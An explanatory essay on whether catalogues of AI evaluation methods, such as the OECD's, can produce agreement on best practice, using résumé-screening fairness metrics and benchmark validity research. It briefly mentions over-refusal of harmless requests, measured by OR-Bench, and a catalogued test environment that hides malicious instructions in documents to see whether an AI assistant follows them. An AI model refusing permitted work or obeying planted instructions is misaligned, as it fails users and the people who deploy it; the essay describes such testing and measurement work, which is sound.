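# Can Studying AI Evaluation Metrics and Methods Produce Agreement on Best Practice?

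## The argument that cataloguing evaluation methods leads to agreement

AI evaluation is the practice of testing an artificial intelligence system to learn what it can do, where it fails and whether people have good reason to rely on it. Developers test their own systems before release, government bodies test systems that might be dangerous, and companies that buy AI test it against the job they want done. Their methods vary widely. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called for comments on a draft testing guide. The call, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Governments also regulate AI differently, but in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (July 2026), Lee Tiedrich sees a consensus forming among governments and leading experts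 that current evaluations fall short, often failing to anticipate how a system will perform in real use. That consensus does not settle which tests should replace the current ones.

One response is to collect the existing methods in one place so that people can compare them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, does this in its online *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The catalogue's stated aim is for practitioners to share and compare what they use and "build upon each other's efforts to create global best practices". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) similarly propose, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, an interactive repository where a researcher could look up the metrics best suited to a particular test. They expect it to bring some standardisation while leaving evaluators free to choose.

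### The basic terms in one example

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read résumés and choose which applicants to interview. Of the 200 men and 200 women who apply, the model advances 60 men and 45 women. Is the screening fair?

Nobody can observe fairness directly. It is a construct, a property that evaluators have to infer from things they can observe, such as the share of each group that the screener advances. That share is the group's selection rate: 30% for the men and 22.5% for the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

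impact ratio = 22.5% ÷ 30% = 0.75

The impact ratio is a metric, meaning a rule that turns a system's observed behaviour into a number. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators against confusing a metric with the quality it stands for, because someone who treats the impact ratio as fairness itself can no longer ask whether it is a suitable measure of fairness.

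A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such test items for résumé screeners in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions and, for each, had language models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made weaker versions by deleting some required qualifications and stronger versions by adding some preferred ones. Because they knew which résumé in each pair was better, they could score a screener by how often it picked that one. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored 96%, compared with 50% for random choice.

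Besides the items and the score, an evaluation method includes the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, the analysis and the way evaluators report what they found. Small decisions about these can change the result a good deal. Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in signals of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. If the screener is allowed to decline to choose between them, it should decline, but if it has to choose, the best it can do is pick each group about half the time. A screener that never declined and effectively picked at random would fail completely under the first set of instructions and do perfectly under the second.

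"Tool" is the broadest of these terms. The OECD uses it for almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, including software, guidelines and staff training. A catalogue is an organised collection of tools or metrics, and its compilers may describe the entries without judging them.

That leaves validity and reliability, the two standards for judging a measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models to score other models' answers, links validity to systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time, and reliability to random error, which makes results vary when someone repeats the same procedure. If the employer runs the same 400 résumés through the screener three times and gets impact ratios of 0.75, 0.91 and 0.68, the audit is unreliable. If it gets 0.75 every time, the audit is reliable, but 0.75 may still be a poor guide to whether the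 screener is fair. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the construct people say it measures.

Validity applies to two instruments in this example, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the screener, which is supposed to measure how well applicants suit the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), draws on the 1964 Civil Rights Act to ask whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The second is the auditor's metric, which measures the screener. An invalid screener can do well on an auditor's fairness metric. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screeners, points out that a system can look unbiased because it cannot tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

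### The five premises

A lot has to be true for a catalogue to lead evaluators to best practice. Best practice here means a method that people recommend because they believe it works better than the known alternatives.

1. A catalogue gathers the methods that matter and makes them comparable.
2. Metrics filed under one property measure that property.
3. Results are stable enough to show which method is better.
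4. Evaluators agree on which properties make a system trustworthy.
5. Evaluators adopt what comparison favours, and what they adopt is good.

Therefore, studying and comparing the methods in a catalogue will bring evaluators to agree on best practice.

The employer's search for a way to test the screener for bias shows why the argument depends on each of these. Comparing entries can only identify the best method in the catalogue, so the catalogue must include the good methods and describe them in a way that lets the employer compare them. *Tools for trustworthy AI*, the report behind the OECD's catalogue, sets out a framework for making such comparisons.

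Say the employer finds two metrics listed under "fairness". If one tracks selection rates and the other tracks how politely the system words its rejections, comparing them will not show which measures fairness better, because they measure different things. If both measure fairness but each gives a different number every time the employer runs it, the employer cannot tell whether one metric is really better or only did better by chance.

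The choice of test also depends on what the employer wants to know. An employer might call a screener trustworthy if it finds good candidates, while a trade union might also want rejected applicants to get an explanation. Official definitions of trustworthiness also list different properties. People who want different things from a system will rank the available tests differently, however good the catalogue is.

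The last premise combines a prediction that people will use the methods that come out ahead with a judgement that those methods deserve to be used. Either could be true without the other, since employers might ignore a sound metric in the catalogue for years, or a poor one might become widely used.

Some of the argument's premises matter more than others. If evaluators never agree on which properties make a system trustworthy, they could still agree on the best test of each property. An employer and a union, for example, could accept the same fairness test while disagreeing about how much fairness should count against accuracy. That would be less than the OECD aims for, but still an achievement. But if the metrics catalogued under "fairness" measure something else, evaluators might repeat their tests perfectly and unanimously adopt the metric that performs best, and still have no best practice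 for testing fairness.

### Convergence and consensus

"Agreement" can mean convergence, where evaluators do the same thing, or consensus, where they have talked it over and concluded that they should.

Political scientists have worked on this distinction because governments often end up with similar laws. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines convergence as growing similarity between policies over time, "regardless of the causal processes". The same definition works for evaluation methods. Consensus requires more. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary for technical standards, gives the definition that international standards bodies use, which is general agreement reached by a process that seeks to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The agreement need not be unanimous, but there must be no sustained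 opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

Suppose three employers all report an impact ratio. The first operates in New York City, where employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless they ensure that someone has done a bias audit, as *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains. Its publisher, DCWP, is the city department that enforces the law. The second employer reports the ratio because its competitors do. Only the third tried several metrics and chose this one. Their methods have converged without consensus, and two of the three have never considered an alternative. Consensus can also exist without convergence, as when a committee debates a method thoroughly and endorses it, but hardly anyone adopts it.

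Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, list five causes of convergence between countries: one power imposes a policy on others, countries bind themselves by treaty, they compete for business, they exchange information, or they independently find the same answer to the same problem. A catalogue works by exchanging information. Within this category, they separate lesson-drawing, where a government asks whether a programme in force elsewhere would also work at home, from emulation, where it copies a widely used model out of a desire to conform. The argument for catalogues depends on something like lesson-drawing. But the most popular entry in a catalogue may well also be the most suitable, so an employer's choice alone doesn't show whether the employer compared the entries.

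Knill also describes several ways to measure convergence, two of which matter here. Sigma-convergence occurs when variation within a group shrinks, and delta-convergence occurs when its members move closer to an exemplary model. If ten auditors use six metrics between them one year and two the next, variation has fallen, even if the two remaining metrics are poor. Agreement on best practice requires auditors to move towards a good method, and Knill points out that evidence of sigma-convergence does not establish delta-convergence.

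### Four things evaluators can agree on

People who say that evaluators agree, or should agree, may mean any of four things. Evaluators can share a vocabulary, so that they mean the same thing by "bias" or "validation"; a procedure for choosing test cases, running the system and recording what it does; a metric; or a threshold, the score at which a system passes.

Suppose the employer hires two auditors, Ana and Ben, to examine its screener. They begin by agreeing on vocabulary, which is not trivial, since NIST has invited comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification in its draft framework for AI testing. For hiring, New York City (2021) defines a bias audit in law as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must include testing the tool for disparate impact, which roughly means that a practice falls more heavily on one group than on another.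 Ana and Ben both accept this definition, but they test different things. Ana pulls the records of the 400 real applicants and finds that women advance less often. Ben writes pairs of equally qualified résumés, with men's names on some and women's on others, and may find no preference at all, because the gap in Ana's records could come from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

So they settle on a procedure, and both work from the 400 records. Suppose that 80 of the men and 60 of the women were qualified for the job, and that the screener advanced 48 of those men and 36 of those women. Ana calculates the impact ratio and gets 0.75, well short of equality. Ben calculates the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between the groups' selection rates among qualified applicants only. Both rates are 60%, so his gap is zero. Only Ana finds a disparity, though neither has made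 an arithmetical mistake. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) deals with this by reporting both metrics and a third, the difference between selection rates. That is a sensible way to inform readers, but it does not tell them which metric should decide the matter.

Suppose Ben gives way and they both adopt the impact ratio, so each gets 0.75. Ana applies the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 signals adverse impact, and fails the screener. Ben follows *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring-algorithm data that counts a disparity as adverse impact only if it is both large enough to matter in practice and statistically significant. With 400 applicants, a standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that if the screener favoured neither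 sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about nine times in a hundred. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so Ben finds no adverse impact. If 800 people had applied and the rates at which men and women advanced had stayed the same, the p-value would have been about 0.02 and Ben would have failed the screener too.

Evaluators do not have to reach the four levels in order. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that the city's rules specify how to calculate selection and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Two employers with opposite views of what fairness means can therefore calculate the same statistic. Evaluators can also agree on a procedure without agreeing on what result counts as a pass. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published a best-practice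 guide to running evaluations that excludes the interpretation of results.

Political science has a precedent for sorting agreement by level. Knill cites a 1993 distinction by Peter Hall between the ideas behind a policy, the instruments that carry it out and the settings of those instruments. On this view, settings converge most easily and ideas least easily, because a government can adjust a number without rethinking anything fundamental. Knill adds that other scholars dispute this. Although a pass mark looks like a setting and is easy to change from 0.80 to 0.90, choosing it also means deciding how large a disparity applicants should have to put up with, which involves people's fundamental ideas.

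The American pass mark is now in doubt. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies share. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC said that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. If the EEOC rescinds those portions, Ana and Ben can still calculate an impact ratio of 0.75, but Ana will have less official support for calling it a failure.

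## Catalogues of tools and metrics

The argument's first premise is that a catalogue gathers the methods that matter and makes them comparable. Catalogues are one of several kinds of document that bring evaluation methods together, and each kind supports different conclusions. The impact ratio, for example, is a metric that compares the rates at which a screener advances two groups. An employer who finds it in a catalogue learns how to calculate it and which property the compilers associate with it. A systematic review is a search of published research under stated rules, so that others can repeat it. It can show how often researchers have used the impact ratio and what they have used instead. A meta-evaluation tests the metric itself. Researchers might build ten screeners, five of them deliberately biased, and check whether the impact ratio identifies those five. A standard records what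 a recognised body wants evaluators to do, but the committee behind it may not have looked at any such test.

Of these, only the meta-evaluation bears directly on whether the impact ratio works. People can easily lose track of the difference because a catalogue can contain all the others. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, has been adding published AI standards to the OECD's catalogue, which also lists software packages and training courses. Listing them together does not change the authority of the standards or give any to the software.

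### From submission to listing

Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's catalogue, whether or not they made it, and the organisation's Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity. The Secretariat also automatically collects the AI projects with the most stars and forks on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A star works like a bookmark, and a fork is a user's own copy of a project to work on.

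The OECD describes the cut-off in two ways, so the number of projects admitted is unclear. One passage puts it at the 99th percentile and another at the 90th percentile for each of the organisation's AI principles. Out of 1,000 projects on fairness, the stricter rule would admit about ten and the looser one about a hundred. Popularity is a poor sign of quality, but the filter also affects the first premise more directly, because a new method, or one that only a few hospital statisticians need, will have few stars however good it is. Such a method will enter the catalogue only if somebody submits it.

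ChatGPT then labels the GitHub projects by principle, purpose, lifecycle stage and intended user, and the labels are reviewed. Entries are comparable largely because of these labels, since an employer looking for fairness tests will start by filtering on "fairness".

Some of the labels on metrics are loose. SacreBLEU is a program that scores machine translations by how closely their wording matches a human translator's. The OECD's entry links it to robustness and transparency because a lower score on noisy or unfamiliar text reveals a lack of robustness. By that reasoning almost any performance metric is a robustness metric, because an evaluator can calculate it twice under different conditions. The OECD is more careful in its entry for GLEU, a related translation metric, where it calls the link to robustness indirect and warns that GLEU does not test how a model copes with adversarial inputs,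 extreme noise or faults.

The OECD's entry for "conditional demographic disparity" is more plainly wrong, because it describes ordinary demographic disparity. In its example, a college shows a disparity because women make up 46% of the applicants it rejects but 32% of those it accepts. The conditional version makes that comparison within each department and then averages the results, in case women mostly applied to departments that reject most people. An employer who followed the entry correctly would therefore calculate the wrong metric.

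The OECD asks organisations to update their entries in a biannual review, and its policy is to remove any initiative that goes two years without an update. It also attaches a disclaimer that the tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its member countries, which seems to conflict with its promise that the Secretariat vets submissions. Both statements can be true if staff check whether an entry describes a tool fairly but not whether the tool works.

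Vendors have a reason to blur that distinction. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits and governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and then listed "the approved tools". These included the bias audit it offers for New York City's hiring law. An employer shopping for an audit could easily mistake the listing for a recommendation.

### The metrics feed after Papers with Code closed

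The catalogue has relied partly on Papers with Code for its metrics. This free website linked research papers to their code and ranked benchmark results. The OECD describes a process that retrieves AI papers from the site, identifies the metrics in them and publishes those metrics with "use cases", which are examples of someone applying the metric. ChatGPT again supplies some of the labels.

Coursera reports that Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, although its data remains public. According to Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026), the interface that let other programs fetch the site's records stopped responding that month, and no single service has replaced it. Niels, a member of the open-source team at the AI company Hugging Face, has been working on a revival in which AI agents read the papers and Niels checks the results.

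After Papers with Code shut down, new material almost stopped arriving in at least one part of the OECD's catalogue, and duplicates made the list look active. In December 2025, the list of use cases labelled "Recognition/object detection" included six with upload dates after the shutdown, but five of them matched entries already on the list from January 2025. One of those five was a paper on testing whether language models are safe for business tasks, which has nothing to do with detecting objects. In July 2026, a year after the shutdown, the OECD still named Papers with Code as its source of new metrics, though people can also submit metrics by hand.

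The older links between metrics and use cases are unreliable too. The OECD's entry for BLEU, the translation metric on which SacreBLEU is based, lists use cases that include papers on forecasting traffic, estimating the posture of moving people from video, and making animated characters dance to music. Most of these use cases date from a single day in November 2023.

This matters because the catalogue displays the number of use cases next to each metric. In May 2026, the OECD's list showed 175 for accuracy and 15 for BLEU. Anonymity set size had the second most, with 39. This privacy metric counts the people among whom an adversary cannot pick out a given individual. Because of links like those under BLEU, these figures can't be used even as a rough guide to what evaluators use in practice, though a newcomer would naturally read them that way.

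The catalogue's current size is hard to determine. The metrics section held around a hundred entries or more in November 2025, judging by the length of the OECD's list. The list of tools was still growing in mid-November 2026, when its newest entries were a week old, but the OECD displayed no total there.

### Crowded and thin areas

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, found a total of 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, schemes certifying that an AI system or organisation meets certain criteria.

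The tools' most common objective was transparency, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had far fewer tools. Most tools were technical or procedural, and educational ones, such as training courses, were the least common. Papademas and colleagues conclude that developers have built tools for whatever is easiest or most in demand, and have neglected problems that are newer, harder or less often covered by legal requirements.

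That may be right, but the counts alone don't establish it. The paper uses the OECD's labels without checking them independently, a limitation it acknowledges. This could matter for explainability. Papademas and colleagues suggest that there are few explainability tools partly because people don't clearly distinguish explainability from transparency. If so, some explainability tools may already be in the catalogue under "transparency", which would explain part of the gap.

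The paper also acknowledges that its results are limited by what the catalogue includes and by any bias in how entries are added. Because so many technical tools come from GitHub, an area may have few entries because developers have little to offer or because they keep their work off GitHub. A small number of tools also doesn't show that an area is badly served, since three good security tests might be more useful than 50 mediocre ones.

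The situation may also have changed since July 2025. In mid-November 2026, at least six of the first 20 entries on the OECD's list concerned security. One is a test environment that hides malicious instructions in documents and records whether an AI assistant follows them. Another grades the connectors that AI agents use to reach outside tools and data.

Papademas and colleagues also report an imbalance between stages of an AI system's life. Certification schemes focus on testing a finished system and monitoring it in use, with less coverage of planning, design and data collection. The paper's abstract extends this finding to tools in general, but the lifecycle counts cover only the 24 marks. The imbalance is also to be expected, since certification usually requires a finished product. The marks' intended audience is a better reason for concern. They are mostly aimed at data scientists, developers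 and business leaders, and seldom at policymakers or regulators, so someone trying to judge a system from outside the company that built it will find less help.

A total such as 938 is also a poor guide to how many methods an evaluator could compare, because the entries differ so much that it can be meaningless to ask which works best. In August 2026, the OECD's list included an AI model, Amazon Nova Premier, and a program that looks for anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings. By November the OECD had added a checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data, and a charter in which cybersecurity firms commit to using AI responsibly.

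An employer with a résumé screener would have to narrow the list to tools that do the same job. One candidate, which the OECD added on 4 November 2026, is a beginner's program that calculates each group's approval rate from a spreadsheet of decisions and reports the difference. Its entry describes this calculation, but the employer would still need to know whether a difference in approval rates is the right measure and how the program compares with similar tools on the same data.

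### The four-fifths rule outside its legal setting

Listing a method in a catalogue can also help it spread to uses it doesn't suit. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, examined 18 tools for governing AI, most of them published by governments and international bodies. Seven of the tools (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised: SHAP and LIME, which are techniques for explaining a model's output, and the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact in hiring.

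The résumé screener advanced 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. It failed the rule because its impact ratio of 0.75 was below 0.80. If it had advanced three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and would not have signaled adverse impact.

Under American employment law, those three women are not supposed to be the difference between fair and unfair hiring. The guidelines that contain the rule state that federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but that a smaller gap may sometimes count and a larger one may not. Kaye and Dixon recount that in June 2023 the chair of the EEOC described the rule as a check the agency uses at the start of an investigation. The investigation then turns to questions that the ratio cannot resolve, such as whether the selection procedure measures something the job requires.

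Programmers have since built the 80% benchmark into general-purpose fairness software, which leaves out those later questions. Kaye and Dixon trace it to Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes an algorithm called the Disparate Impact Remover, whose documentation cites 2015 research that turned the benchmark into a mathematical measure of disparate impact. Only one of the 18 governance tools named the four-fifths rule. Others referred to one of the software packages, so a reader could adopt the benchmark without learning that it came from American hiring guidelines.

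The four-fifths rule can be very misleading outside hiring. IBM's documentation page *Disparate impact evaluation metric* defines a ratio of favourable outcomes for machine learning models in general. A welfare agency, for example, might use a model to flag claims for fraud investigation. If the model flags 10 of every 1,000 claims from one group and 20 of every 1,000 from another, the rates of the favourable outcome, not being flagged, are 99% and 98%, and the ratio is about 0.99. That is close to parity and easily passes the four-fifths rule, yet claims from the second group are twice as likely to be flagged for investigation.

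When a Singaporean bank or a Chilean ministry applies the 80% benchmark, it also has no American agency's backing, and local bodies may never have considered whether a 20% shortfall is tolerable there. If the EEOC goes ahead with its plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, the benchmark could lose its official support in the United States too, but software that contains the 0.80 threshold will keep applying it until someone edits the code.

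The 39% figure overstates how many of the tools were faulty, because Kaye and Dixon counted any tool that mentioned one of the three methods. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP in its testing, but an American government framework only names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that might be worth considering. Singapore's financial regulator is also among the seven, although one of its documents warns that explanation methods may themselves introduce bias. Kaye put the finding more strongly, telling the journalist Justin Hendrix that 38% of the tools included "faulty AI fixes" (Hendrix, 2024, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*). The review supports only the narrower conclusion that official guidance often pointed readers towards disputed methods.

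The last of the seven was the OECD's catalogue itself, with 15 entries on the list. Three were the fairness packages, and the other 12 were explanation methods or mathematically related methods. Not all 12 deserved the criticism. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, for instance, estimate how much each piece of training data is worth, so objections to SHAP as an explanation of a model's decisions do not automatically apply to them.

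Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, accepted the review's concerns. Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Perset said the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any, but was working on a way for people to report problems. SHAP and LIME were still on the OECD's list of metrics in November 2025, two years after the review.

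Kaye told Hendrix that methods need better evaluation before publication, especially when the publisher is as influential as the OECD. Perset's reply has some force, though. If testing a tool properly took one person a week, testing all 938 would take that person 18 years, and many of the tools would have changed in the meantime. Even without testing every tool, the OECD could adopt another of Kaye and Dixon's suggestions and label each one with its developer, its release date, the results of any validation and the contexts in which people should not use it. The people who submit tools could supply most of that information. The label "designed for US hiring decisions" would have prevented much of the trouble over the four-fifths rule, and readers could see from a blank validation entry that no results had been provided.

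### Catalogues that hold more than descriptions

Other catalogues give readers more information. The UK's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, which the government launched in June 2023 with the trade association techUK, consists largely of case studies in which organisations describe how they assessed an AI system. A case study can show that a method is practicable and what it was like to use, which is hard to learn from a definition, but it does not show that another method would have done worse. The contributors also have an interest in the matter, since, as Kaye and Dixon point out, some of the products come from techUK's own members. Like the OECD, the British government says that inclusion is not an endorsement.

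NIST has opened its catalogue, the Metrology Center, to publicly reviewed submissions. Each submission proposes a single metric or measurement method, and the reviewers' discussion of it stays online. That could help evaluators, because objections to a metric are often more useful than its definition. Entries give a short definition and references to research, and many also point to software. But NIST states that listing a method does not mean it has endorsed the method, validated it or found it suitable.

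NHS England's *Evaluation Method Catalogue* avoids some of the OECD's labelling problems by describing metrics according to what they compute. Its entry for BLEU describes a count of the short word sequences an output shares with a reference text, with a penalty for brevity, and makes no claim about robustness or transparency. A hospital choosing how to check AI-written summaries would have to work out for itself whether shared word sequences matter, but without a label suggesting that they do.

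Inspect Evals is a public collection of runnable tests written for Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute. Each entry includes the code that presents the test items to a model and scores the answers. An evaluator can therefore run two tests of the same ability on the same model and check whether the results agree, whereas a reader of the OECD's catalogue can only compare descriptions. If the results disagree, rerunning the tests will not show which test is right.

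To find that out, somebody has to try the tests on cases where the answer is already known, as in the example of the ten screeners. A catalogue would be much better if it published the results of such trials, but compiling entries does not produce them. Compiling can establish that a method exists, who made it and what they say it is for. That is enough to keep an evaluator from reinventing a test or overlooking an alternative, but it cannot show that one listed method is better than another, or that a method missing from the list does not exist. The first premise therefore holds only in a weak form. The OECD has gathered a great many methods, with gaps of uncertain size, and has made their descriptions comparable, some of which are inaccurate, but it has not made their performance comparable.

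## Whether a metric measures the property it is named for

The argument's second premise is that metrics filed under a property measure that property. The OECD's catalogue links a translation metric to robustness and transparency, but anyone who reads that entry closely can see the mismatch. A mismatch is harder to notice in a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, which seems to test for bias. Such a benchmark may mostly test something else, and reading the questions will not always reveal this.

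Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they study traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a practical way to check it by comparing the correlations among several tests. Samuel Messick later treated the other kinds of validity as evidence for construct validity. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this work to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*, arguing that people who disagree over a fairness metric may actually disagree about what fairness is.

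### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the important parts of a property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. The benchmark would therefore leave out arithmetic with large numbers, which was difficult for language models at the time.

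A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other metrics of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less closely with metrics of other properties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates both with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. But if MATH scores tracked scores on a history quiz as closely as they tracked FrontierMath scores, there would be little evidence that either benchmark measures a specifically mathematical ability.

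Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict later performance. Suppose an evaluator tests the robustness of résumé screeners using files with typing errors and odd layouts. The test has predictive validity if the screeners that score well later make fewer mistakes on real applicants' messy files.

### A worked correlation table

Suppose an evaluator tests 50 language models with four metrics, two for fairness and two for robustness. For each property, one metric uses multiple-choice questions and the other uses questions that the models answer in their own words. The evaluator ranks the models on each metric and calculates the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows three patterns the evaluator might find.

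| Pair of metrics | Labels are right | Format drives scores | General ability drives scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (multiple choice) and fairness (open) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Robustness (multiple choice) and robustness (open) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fairness (multiple choice) and robustness (multiple choice) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fairness (open) and robustness (open) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fairness (multiple choice) and robustness (open) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
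| Fairness (open) and robustness (multiple choice) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the metrics measure the properties they are named for, the two fairness metrics correlate strongly despite their different formats, and neither correlates much with the robustness metrics. (Measurement noise keeps the correlations below 1.) If format drives the scores, the two multiple-choice tests correlate with each other, and so do the two open-answer tests. A model's score on the multiple-choice fairness test then depends more on how it handles multiple-choice questions than on how it treats people.

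An evaluator with only multiple-choice tests could not discover this, because two multiple-choice fairness metrics would correlate strongly under any of the three explanations. Campbell and Fiske's design therefore requires measuring every property by every method.

Even the first pattern would not prove that the fairness metrics measure fairness. Both might measure politeness, which would also distinguish them from robustness metrics. Correlations can show that two metrics have something in common, but someone has to read the questions to judge what it is.

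### Concept and format in real benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They then dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they asked what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Rankings were more alike when the benchmarks shared a concept (a coefficient of 0.14 in their regression), but sharing a format had about twice the effect (0.28). They had sorted the formats into multiple choice, free responses that must match a set answer, and free responses scored by a language model acting as judge. When they reduced these to two groups, judge-scored and all others, the coefficient for format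 rose to 0.53 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

These results look like the table's second pattern, except that multiple choice and exact-match answers did not separate clearly. Whether a judge model did the scoring mattered most. The estimates are also rougher than they appear in the table, because nobody designed these benchmarks to cover every concept in every format.

The bias benchmarks showed a similar effect. Model rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark resembled each other more than rankings for gender bias on different benchmarks did. If the benchmarks all measured a single property called "gender bias", a model's ranking for it should be similar from one benchmark to another.

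BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias metric, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The difference in average correlation was modest, at 0.15. But BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model, so a buyer who compares those results may be comparing reasoning ability.

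Some benchmarks' names were well supported. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, and its results agreed far more with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of any capability benchmark Desai and colleagues tried.

Agreement was weakest among safety benchmarks. Those on refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. Desai and colleagues rightly do not conclude from this that the benchmarks are bad. They point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another, and this is not considered a flaw. If safety also combines several distinct properties, good tests of different properties may give largely unrelated results, and a catalogue should not list those tests under one heading as though they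 were alternatives.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found that "safety" is too broad a label. Across eight safety benchmarks, a single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation among models, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Even the five benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests were spread over all three factors.

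The three factors also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored every benchmark in the first group. A classifier and a text-similarity model scored the two in the second, and a search for set phrases scored the two in the third. The factors may therefore partly reflect differences in scoring method rather than different kinds of safety.

### What benchmark developers report

Developers could run checks like these before they release a benchmark. Bean and colleagues reviewed how often developers offer any evidence that their benchmarks are valid. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for terms about benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. They then used a language model to screen out clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

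Of those papers, 78% defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. About 12% took all their test items from easily available data, and another 27% took some of them that way. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar properties, a necessary first step in checking convergent validity.

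These figures describe what authors wrote, so they can't establish how many benchmarks are invalid. A benchmark may work well even if its authors never discuss validity. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Judging these matters is also difficult. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

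Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. They ask developers to define the property, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models that were trained on the questions, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the claim to validity.

They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and found it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They were less sure that it tests logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A GSM8K score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A catalogue that labels a metric with a single word, such as "reasoning", doesn't record which claim the score supports.

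### Safety scores that track general ability

In the table's third pattern, all four metrics correlate with one another because they mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks had this problem. They combined each model's results on a dozen capability benchmarks into one score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation among models as possible. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

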